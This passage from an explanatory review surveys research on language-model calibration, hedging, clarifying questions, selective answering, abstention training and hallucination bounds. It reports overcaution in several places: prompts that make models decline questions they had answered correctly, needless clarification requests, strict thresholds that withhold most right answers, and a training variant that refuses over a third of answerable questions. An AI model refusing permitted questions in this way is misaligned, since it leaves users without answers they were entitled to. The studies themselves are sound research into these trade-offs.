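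Fine-tuning reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions with similar fees and expert accuracies, though the models became less consistent between situations where asking the expert was worth the same. A simpler remedy is to let ordinary code make the decision. In a trivia task with eight models, You and colleagues did this by applying the inequality to each model's recalibrated stated confidence, which earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. Replacing the confidence for each question with the model's overall accuracy worked just as well, so the gain came from accounting for the fee and the expert's accuracy, not from knowing which questions the model was likely to get wrong.

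## Does the model's uncertainty reach its reply?

A model can detect a problem with a question and still reply as if there were none. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, a study from May, Su and Cardie (2026) tested detection and behaviour separately on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Ten models first judged whether each question was ambiguous. The same models then answered the questions, and a judge model recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. These are the results for six of them:

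| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous / clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous / clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% / 61.9% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% / 51.8% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% / 68.2% | 1.9% / 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% / 61.6% | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% / 30.4% | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% / 5.9% | 0.5% / 0.0% |

The ten models recognized between 15% and 80% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but they asked clarifying questions 0.2% to 4.9% of the time. Describing this recognition as knowledge would be generous, because GPT-4o also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen barely distinguished the two kinds.

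The second number probably makes the models look slightly worse than they are. They were prompted for an answer, and the judge had no category for replies that cover several readings, so it would have counted such replies as ordinary answers. All of these models are also old now.

Su and Cardie repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. GPT-4o now called 62% of the ambiguous questions and 36% of the clear ones ambiguous. Both rates were lower than before, but the gap between them grew from 18 to 27 points, and the gap grew for nine of the ten models. Yet no model asked for clarification on more of the ambiguous questions than before, and the highest rate was 2.4%. Su and Cardie think the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. They also suspect that training rewards models for direct answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, but their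 experiment didn't test this.

### Wording that matches the model's own uncertainty

Hedging raises the same problem as asking. A model whose answers vary from sample to sample may still state each one flatly, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that models aim for faithful uncertainty, where the firmness of the wording matches the model's internal confidence. The model should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" when it might well give a different one.

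A reply can be faithful to the model's uncertainty and still be wrong. If a model gives the same false date in every sample, it is faithful when it states that date firmly, even though this misleads the reader. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They argue that faithfulness is more achievable than matching the facts because it depends only on what is inside the model, while no internal signal is certain to reveal whether an answer is true.

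Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness for 19 models on ten datasets. They split each reply into $N$ claims. For each claim, one language model rated how decisive the wording was, $d_n$, and checked 20 further replies to see how many contradicted the claim. The share that didn't is the internal confidence $c_n$. The faithfulness of the reply is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |d_n - c_n|$$

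Suppose a reply gives a person's birthplace, which every sample supports, and a birthday, which only 40% of samples support. If the model states both flatly, the score is 1 − (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. If it writes "possibly" before the birthday and the judge rates that wording at 40%, the score is 1. The judge's ratings only roughly match those of human readers, with a correlation of about 0.67.

The researchers average the scores across each dataset so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that never expresses uncertainty then scores about 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, GPT-5 averaged 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.48. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised these averages only to 0.64 and 0.61, even with the best of four wordings chosen for each dataset.

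### Prompts and training for faithful wording

MetaFaith gives a strong model a master prompt and has it write a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question. The most effective system prompts describe the model as highly aware of its own certainty and include examples of hedging phrases. The method needs no training or access to the model's internals. It raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a simple one, and people preferred the replies it produced to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

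Much of the gain came from the hedging examples. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction, about 0.69 with prompts that gave only these examples, and 0.75 with the full method. The examples alone also produced at least half of the improvement in the other three models tested this way.

A score of 0.75 doesn't show that a model hedges more where it is less sure. A model that worded every claim as a fifty-fifty guess, a verbal version of the flat model, would also get 0.75, because its wording would be 25 points away from its confidence on average.

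Liu and colleagues also found that methods for matching confidence to the facts can reduce faithfulness. They tested three methods on four models and four datasets, where faithfulness had started between 0.39 and 0.62. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.21 with SAR, which gives relevant words more weight when estimating uncertainty, and to between 0.17 and 0.28 with FaR, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering. Temperature scaling raised faithfulness in 11 of the 16 model-dataset pairs.

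These results need careful interpretation because the methods work partly by changing the confidence estimate that the wording is compared with. SAR lowers the estimate but leaves the reply unchanged. Temperature scaling helped mostly by moving the estimate closer to wording that was already too firm. FaR did change the replies, and made them more decisive. A correction to the confidence score reaches the user only if the developer also changes the reply's wording.

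Training can make a model's replies reflect its uncertainty better than prompting can. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches the agreement among its samples. The training gives extra weight to good replies for which the model also predicts how faithful its scores are. A second model then turns the scores into hedges that suit the audience. On a revised faithfulness score, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with MetaFaith prompts, scored 0.61 and 0.70. MetaFaith prompts lowered the two small models' accuracy by 3 and 4 points, while the training raised it.

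### What readers take "probably" to mean

A hedge also has to convey the model's confidence accurately to the reader. People read "likely" as anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain, so *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) represents each phrase as a beta distribution over probabilities, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means that readers agree more closely. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which is centred on 50% but wide.

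The researchers first compared the wording of 2,662 chest X-ray reports by radiologists with later findings from more detailed CT scans. The radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". Their proposed correction replaces some phrases with others, for example by changing 30% of a writer's uses of "likely" to "maybe".

The same correction worked for language models when their calibration error was high. On questions about common misconceptions, it reduced ECE from 0.22 to 0.10 for GPT-4o's phrases and from 0.25 to 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It did not help on science questions, where the ECE of both models was already 0.07 or lower. But GPT-4o had supplied the phrases and their meanings for these tests, and calibration was worse with meanings taken from a survey of people. The low errors may therefore not hold for human readers.

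Swapping single phrases ignores the rest of the sentence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) introduces RALC, a method that rewrites the whole reply instead. RALC first samples 20 answers, groups them by meaning and keeps one from the largest group. If that group has 12 members, the confidence in the answer is the distribution Beta(12, 8), which has a mean of 60%.

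Platt scaling, fitted on answers marked right or wrong, corrects the average. If answers with 60% agreement are right only 40% of the time, the distribution becomes Beta(8, 12), which has an average of 0.4 and parameters that still sum to 20. RALC has a list of hedging phrases, each with its own distribution of perceived confidence, and it finds the five closest to Beta(8, 12). A language model then rewrites the answer using those phrases as a guide. The method can also start from token probabilities or from the confidence that readers would infer from the original wording.

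Yeh and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three question sets. They used the first 30% of each set, with correctness labels, to fit the correction and the other 70% to test it. The calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59% when agreement among answers was the signal. It still fell by 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different question set, so a developer may not need labels for every new subject. RALC also did better than prompting the models to hedge. The rewriting model followed the intended confidence much less closely without the list of phrases.

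The study also reports large gains in "faithfulness", which it measures by how much a reader would have to revise their belief on learning whether the answer was right. This measure compares the reply's wording with the truth rather than with the model's internal state.

The readers in this study were three small language models. The same models rated both the phrases for the list and the rewritten replies, which probably makes the results look better than they would with people. The researchers checked these ratings against human ones, but a trial with human readers would be stronger evidence.

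### Giving a vaguer answer

A model can also express doubt by claiming less. Suppose it gives these answers when asked 100 times when a bridge opened:

| Year | 1958 | 1962 | 1964 | 1967 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 8 |

If the shares match the true chances, "1962" has a 40% chance of being right and "in the 1960s" has 40 + 25 + 15 = 80%. The second answer is fairly reliable without a hedge, but it leaves ten possible years and omits that the model favoured 1962. It may be enough for someone writing a history of the decade, but it is little help to someone planning an anniversary. "In the 1960s, possibly 1962" would give both the more reliable range and the model's preferred year.

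Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, automate this. They sample 100 answers, start with the most common one and add the answers closest to it in meaning to form a series of growing sets. For each set, a language model writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside. They then use labelled questions to find how large the set must be for the claims to reach a chosen accuracy, with a statistical guarantee of the kind used in conformal prediction.

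In one example, Llama 3 8B wrongly gave Kyiv as the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman. The first rewrite replaced Kyiv with "a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine", which was also wrong. The second removed "central or eastern" and was correct.

On a set of hard factual questions, making answers vaguer raised accuracy much more than having the model decline the questions it was least certain about. At high levels of vagueness, the small Llama model was more accurate than GPT-4o, which answered 38.2% of the questions correctly. That comparison favors Llama, because GPT-4o had to give the exact answer. Jiang and colleagues also found that the claims contained steadily less information as accuracy rose. Simply telling the model to be less specific worked worse, because it quickly produced claims with little content.

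The full procedure takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a small model on about 3,800 of the rewrites to produce such claims directly. This training made the claims in biographies more accurate. However, the full procedure can't widen a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample.

### Answering, qualifying, asking or declining

OpenAI and Anthropic both address this choice in their guidelines for how their models should behave. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The second request is close to faithful expression.

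The best choice in an individual case depends on how far apart the outcomes are, not just on how they rank. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point if stated plainly and 0.5 if hedged, a wrong answer loses 3 points if stated plainly and 0.5 if hedged, and declining scores 0. Asking a clarifying question subtracts 0.1 points for the burden on the user. If the user can supply the missing information, the model's chance of being right becomes 95%. The table gives the expected scores.

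| Chance of being right | Answer plainly | Qualify | Decline | Ask, and the user can help | Ask, and the user can't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 60% | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With these values and no chance to ask, the model should decline below 50%, qualify its answer between 50% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. In the first two rows, asking is the best choice if the user can help and wasted effort otherwise. This is why Matsnev's agents rate the request separately from the action.

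Yona and colleagues see more value in qualified answers than OpenAI's ranking suggests. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, about 60% of them are right. Declining to give any of them discards the right ones, while hedging keeps those and turns the rest into hypotheses that the user can check. Yona and colleagues also want the hedge to include the reason for the uncertainty. A user who reads "It depends on which film you mean" can clarify the question, while one who reads "I don't recall who voiced the snake" knows to look elsewhere.

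Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which expressions of uncertainty made users more cautious and improved the accuracy of people working with AI. Yona and colleagues argue, without testing this, that a model can flag one date or one line of code without hedging the whole response. This is their reply to the common objection that users prefer decisive answers. Models may also omit explanations when they matter most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

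Instructions to express uncertainty can also make a model decline too often. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models declined about 1% of questions without such an instruction and about 7% with a simple one, including some they had previously answered correctly. With MetaFaith the rate was about 2%, because the models more often answered with a hedge.

Needless requests for clarification are a problem too. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it classified one of Su and Cardie's questions as ambiguous, it would have asked about 462 ambiguous questions and 263 clear ones, so more than a third of its requests would have been unnecessary. Even a justified request may do little to improve the answer. Based on the gains Baan and colleagues measured, asking every user for clarification would be worthwhile for Gemini 2.5 Flash if the burden of a request were less than about a tenth of the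 value of a correct answer. For Qwen3-8B, the burden would have to be less than a hundredth of that value.

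## Does better calibration reduce confident errors?

A new method that sharply reduces a model's confident errors may have lowered the model's confidence in the same answers, made it decline more often, or improved how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These changes differ greatly in their value to users.

Suppose the flat model from the earlier example, which gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gives every answer 90% confidence. In the table, a confident error is a wrong answer given with more than 80% confidence.

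| Change | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Confident errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| Lower every confidence to 70% | 700 | 300 | 0 | 30% |
| Decline half the questions at random | 350 | 150 | 150 | 30% |
| Decline the obscure half | 475 | 25 | 25 | 5% |

Lowering a model's stated confidence can eliminate confident errors without correcting any answers. This may still help a careful user, who now knows to check everything. Declining half the questions at random halves both the errors and the right answers on average, so the error rate stays the same. If half the questions are obscure and the model gets those wrong more often, declining that half lowers the error rate. To do this, the model needs to have higher confidence on familiar questions than on obscure ones. Unless its answers improve, a model can make fewer errors while answering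 the same share of questions only if its confidence ranks the questions better.

### English-level reliability in African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, the November study of African languages, measured calibration and the number of usable answers. Its main test had 500 four-option questions that professionals had translated from English into 16 African languages. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered each question four times, with the options in different positions. The study used the token probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

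The models averaged about 69% accuracy in English and 35% in the African languages. Their confidence also distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better in English, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.60.

The study then asked how many African-language questions a model could answer as reliably as it answers English ones. If $r(\kappa)$ is the error rate among the fraction $\kappa$ of answers with the highest confidence, the share answerable is

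$$\max\{\kappa : r(\kappa) \le r_{\text{English}}\}$$

where $r_{\text{English}}$ is the same model's error rate when it answers every English question. The average was 7.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 10.4%. Swahili had the highest share, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%.

Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. Qwen2.5-32B was right on 82% of the English questions and 39% of the African-language ones. If it had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered about 48% of the African-language questions, including all 39% it got right, before its error rate exceeded 18%. Its actual share was 7%, because wrong answers were mixed in with right ones even at the top of the ranking. Across all seven models, a perfect ranking would have allowed a share of 50.8%.

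Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error. The study fitted it separately for each model and language on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The average ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share answerable stayed at 7.5% because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, which the scaling left unchanged. Verbalised confidence gave the same result, with an ECE of 0.04 after scaling and an AUROC still near 0.5.

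Recalibration probably did reduce the usual count of confident errors, since few answers would still have had more than 80% confidence. But a developer could have withheld the same answers by raising the threshold on the original scores. Recalibration helps by letting the developer know what a threshold means before using it. It could also help a system that serves many languages by ranking English answers above Swahili ones, though a Swahili speaker would just get fewer answers.

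Even 7.6% is somewhat optimistic, because the study used the correct answers to choose each cutoff. The English standard is also fairly lenient, with error rates from 18% to 45%.

The poor ranking may come partly from the difficulty of the questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was 0.54. Comparing the languages on questions of equal difficulty in English left 54% to 91% of the gap in AUROC, depending on the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so this comparison can't separate weaker confidence from harder questions. Machine translation into English raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 for eight of the smaller models. Helping a model understand the question therefore improved the ranking a little, which rescaling its confidence could not do.

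### Training for the ranking

If users need a good ranking, developers can train for it directly. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, replaced the reward for calibrated confidence with one that depends only on order. Their method, RLSR, pools $N$ answers and ranks them by stated confidence, from 1 for the lowest to $N$ for the highest. An answer with rank $r$ has the weight

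$$\alpha_r = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-1} + \cdots + \frac{1}{N-r+1}$$

The reward is $\alpha_r$ if the answer is right and $-\alpha_r$ if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for an error in the top position is about eight times the penalty for one at the bottom. The reward is the same whether the top answer has 95% confidence or 60%.

Luo and colleagues compared this with RLCR, Damani and colleagues' calibration reward. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions like those in training, many of which came with incomplete or distracting evidence.

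| Measure | Untrained | Calibration reward | Ranking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy at 10% answered | 46.0% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy at 25% answered | 40.6% | 49.0% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy at 50% answered | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |

The ranking-trained model was less well calibrated than the calibration-trained model, but it made fewer errors at every share of questions answered. If each answered 500 of 1,000 questions, the ranking-trained model would make 34 fewer errors. To rule out differences in accuracy, the researchers also looked only at questions that models trained in three ways all got right or all got wrong. On these questions, the calibration-trained model's confidence averaged 45% when it was right and 39% when it was wrong, while the ranking-trained model's averaged 89% and 52%.

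On unfamiliar questions, the calibration reward lowered expected calibration error from 0.40 to 0.23, but it also lowered accuracy among the most confident tenth of answers from 59.1% to 53.5%. Damani and colleagues had found that the same reward improved the ranking of answers by confidence on unfamiliar questions. A calibration reward can therefore improve this ranking, but it doesn't do so reliably.

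A strict limit on errors can make a model withhold most of its right answers. Luo and colleagues wanted at least 75% accuracy on medical exam questions from models that were right 57% to 59% of the time overall. They chose a confidence threshold on one set of questions and applied it to 1,273 others. The ranking-trained model answered 3.0% of these with 78.9% accuracy, which works out to 30 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Compared with answering everything, it avoided more than 500 errors but withheld about 700 right answers. The calibration-trained model answered only 1.4%, with 72.2% accuracy. That is 13 right out of 18, too few answers to tell which model was more accurate.

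Researchers have tried several other ways to improve selective answering. SelectLLM, the method in *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* by Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026), builds the choice of whether to answer into fine-tuning. They report that it abstained better than standard methods on trivia, commonsense and medical questions while accuracy stayed high. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combined a measure of disagreement among answers with a probe that predicts correctness. Together they gave the best trade-off on trivia for some models, but disagreement alone was best for Llama 3.2 3B. SuffiCE, which estimates whether a model has enough evidence, raised accuracy at every tested share of questions answered.

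Ranking answers better by confidence reduces errors only if the system uses the ranking to decide which answers to give. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports better results when a threshold makes that decision, but does not claim that the model refuses more often without one. *I-CALM* (2026) addresses the decision by scoring a right answer 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4. Answering then has the higher expected score only above 70% confidence, since $p-(1-p) > 0.4$ requires $p > 0.7$. On trivia, five models answered 84% to 98% of the questions under this scheme and kept 93% to 99% of their correct answers. Errors fell most for models that had made many to begin with.

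### Confidence in individual claims

A reply often contains several claims, so withholding all of it may remove more correct statements than errors. If three of four claims are right, withholding the reply avoids one error but loses three correct statements. With a confidence score for each claim, a system could flag only the wrong one.

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested this approach in August. A language model splits each reply into claims of at most 15 words. The confidence in a claim $c$ is

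$$\mathrm{conf}(c) = \alpha\,\mathrm{freq}(c) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ver}(c)$$

where $\mathrm{freq}(c)$ is the share of sampled replies that contain the claim and $\mathrm{ver}(c)$ is a confidence score from checking it. The researchers choose the weight $\alpha$ for each model and then apply temperature or Platt scaling.

For GPT-4o on trivia, the method had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole replies. But its AUROC was only 0.623, compared with 0.765. By these scores, a user would have a more accurate idea of the overall error rate and a worse idea of where the errors were. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. The best-calibrated method, Platt scaling, was worse at selecting answers than a method with about 19 times its ECE. (The paper's figures aren't fully consistent, since Llama's AUROC changes after scaling that supposedly preserves the order.)

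The method did badly on questions built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o's ECE rose to 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling, because the model kept repeating and endorsing the same false claims. Having one model cross-examine another for contradictions gave an ECE of 0.112. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that a system needs evidence from outside the model in such cases. Their main results are calibration and ranking scores, which don't show how many errors a user would avoid or how many correct claims they would lose.

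### One added sentence

Errors can also fall for reasons unrelated to calibration. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot from November, gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The material might cover only the first two parts.

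The pilot had 30 cases, from five scenarios with six combinations of material each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times, first with the material alone and then with an added sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to acknowledge any part it didn't cover. A judge model then checked each part of the replies.

| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with instruction |
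|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims on uncovered parts | 71% → 0% | 90% → 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% → 0% | 1% → 7% |
| Covered parts with an added claim, first judge | 25% → 2% | 26% → 8% |
| Covered parts with an added claim, second judge | 56% → 17% | 41% → 19% |

The pilot's instruction had a large effect without any training or confidence threshold. When a calibration method is introduced with new instructions, those instructions could therefore explain the improvement. A fair test would compare the method with the same model given a plain instruction to decline. However, the pilot counted claims as unsupported even if they were true, so the instruction must have suppressed some correct statements along with false ones. The pilot doesn't show how many.

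Most of the remaining failures were overstatements, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also the first judge, missed many of these overstatements. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the second judge, found far more in both models' replies.

Changing the judge also affected the comparison between models. Without the instruction, the first judge marked 54% of Haiku's parts and 44% of Llama's as correctly handled. The second judge marked 30% and 32%, so the models scored about the same. The effect of the instruction on uncovered parts was much more consistent between judges, with rates of 2% and 9% under the second judge. The exact rates are uncertain because one author wrote all the cases and both judges belong to the same model family.

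Telling a model to stay within the supplied material can't help if that material is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, no passage contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage supported a false answer. For one question about who sang a song, the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

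When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence, but an average of 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. Of the answers based on misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted falsehood. Under this instruction, abstaining depends on whether the passages contain enough information, and a misleading passage appears to contain enough. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages are sufficient has the same weakness.

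Setiawan also tried two checks against the model's memory. One has the model answer again without the passages and abstains if the two answers differ. The other uses a separate program to look for passages that contradict the answer from memory. Each loss in this table is a share of the questions that the model answered correctly when given good passages and the plain instruction.

| Method | Answered despite misleading evidence | Correct answers lost with good passages |
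|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | – |
| Reasoning about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Compare with the answer from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Check passages for contradictions | 14.0% | 31.0% |

With good passages, even the plain instruction made the models decline 378 questions that they had answered without it. About 205 of those answers had been wrong and 173 right. Declining the same number at random would have avoided about 163 errors and lost 215 right answers, so the models were only somewhat better than chance at declining the questions they had answered wrongly. The models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at spotting a false passage.

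### Training models to decline

In 2025, even the strongest models often answered questions that had no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 abstained when it should about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention.

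*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) shows that training can change this behaviour even in a 3-billion-parameter model. On answerable questions, the model earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, usually because a maths problem lacked a necessary condition.

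| Model | Answerable: right / wrong / declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% / 32.4% / 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% / 26.4% / 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% / 32.0% / 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% / 22.4% / 20.4% | 68.1% |

Abstain-R1's error rate on answerable questions was 10 points lower than the untrained model's. This is a real improvement because Abstain-R1 still answered almost the same share of them. Part of the drop came from more correct answers. It also declined far more of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%.

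Abstain-R1 compares less favourably with the model trained without unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, it made errors 9.6 points less often but also answered correctly 10.3 points less often. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions, on which Abstain-R1 does much better.

Prompting again accounts for much of the change. Five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, raised the rate at which the untrained model declined to answer from 9.4% to 59.2%. The model could evidently recognise many unanswerable questions once the examples showed how to respond to them. Training still improved accuracy and reduced needless refusals compared with the examples alone.

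The size of the penalty for declining also matters. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for answering "I don't know" to answerable questions, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones. On two other tests, Abstain-R1 declined 9 to 10 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the untrained model did, a much smaller gain than on its own test.

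### Error rates in current models

Newer models make fewer factual errors, but a single published rate rarely shows why. OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes were meant to give the best estimate of the available models' performance. Both the original and revised figures show a large improvement from Sol to Astra, but a hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many questions a model declined to answer.

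*AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' independent test of difficult factual questions, can help answer this question. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches the scoring rule for answering only when confidence is above 50%. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2025 that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

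Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it answers about 12% wrongly and leaves 9% without a full answer. The previous version, Fable 5.1, answered 67% correctly and scored 43 in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and also left 9% without a full answer. The share of wrong answers halved, while the share of questions without a full answer stayed the same. Greater knowledge is enough to explain the drop in errors, because the share of right answers rose by the same 12 percentage points.

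The test also measures hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Fable's rate fell from about 73% to 57%, so when the newer model lacks the answer, it still guesses wrong more often than it declines. Carbon, a Gemini 4 model, now has the lowest rate. The lowest in the earlier ranking was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model so small that it presumably declined nearly every question.

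## What can calibration not fix?

A well-calibrated model can still make confident errors, and one well-known theorem seems to show that calibration itself causes some of them.

### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of the result about birthdays that appear only once in the training text. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday and where. It assumes ideal conditions in which the world never changes, the training text contains no falsehoods, each document is an independent sample that states at most one such fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The result depends mainly on two further assumptions: plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and all the statements missing from the training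 text are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts it missed. Suppose that of ten documents, four state fact A, three state fact B, and one each state C, D and E. If you remove a document at random, there is a 30% chance that none of the other nine states its fact. So about 30% of new documents should state a fact that the first ten don't contain. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

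A model that imitates the text well will also devote about 30% of its output to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all the plausible ones are false, so almost 30% of its statements will be false. The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{\mathrm{MF}} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

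Here $\widehat{\mathrm{MF}}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. $\mathrm{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration, and $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements it could make. The model's hallucination rate is at least $\widehat{\mathrm{MF}}$ minus its miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. Suppose there are a million documents, half of them report a lunch that appears nowhere else, and there are 100,000 falsehoods for every fact. Then a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 49% of its statements about lunch.

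The theorem assumes that unseen facts are equally common on average. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, one of the error terms grows with the size of the training text. In the lunch example, that term would rise from 0.003 to 3,000, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The theorem also defines "calibration" by how often a model writes statements, rather than by whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Statements that the model writes with a probability of one in a million should each make up, on average, a millionth of real text. A model could meet this condition, invent a story about someone's lunch, and then, when asked whether the story is true, correctly reply that it almost certainly isn't. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with calibrated confidence in answers.

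The theorem also allows a miscalibrated model to avoid hallucinating. In the ten-document example, a model that only repeats facts it has seen never hallucinates. Its miscalibration is about 0.3, because it never writes the statements that make up 30% of real text, and subtracting 0.3 reduces the bound to zero. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) similarly shifted a model's probability toward well-learned facts, which reduced hallucination. But the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and miscalibration varied a lot between models, so the theorem is a poor guide to any particular model's error rate.

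Declining to answer is the more useful way to avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to prompts and to training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". A pretrained model still makes errors at about the rate of facts seen once, because it imitates the text and so answers "I don't know" only about as often as that phrase appears there. An assistant can give that answer much more often. Their paper describes a trivial system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and if it reported 100% confidence in the answers it gave, it would be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. So the theorem limits models that only imitate text. It also gives no reason to expect errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times.

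### Errors that look like knowledge

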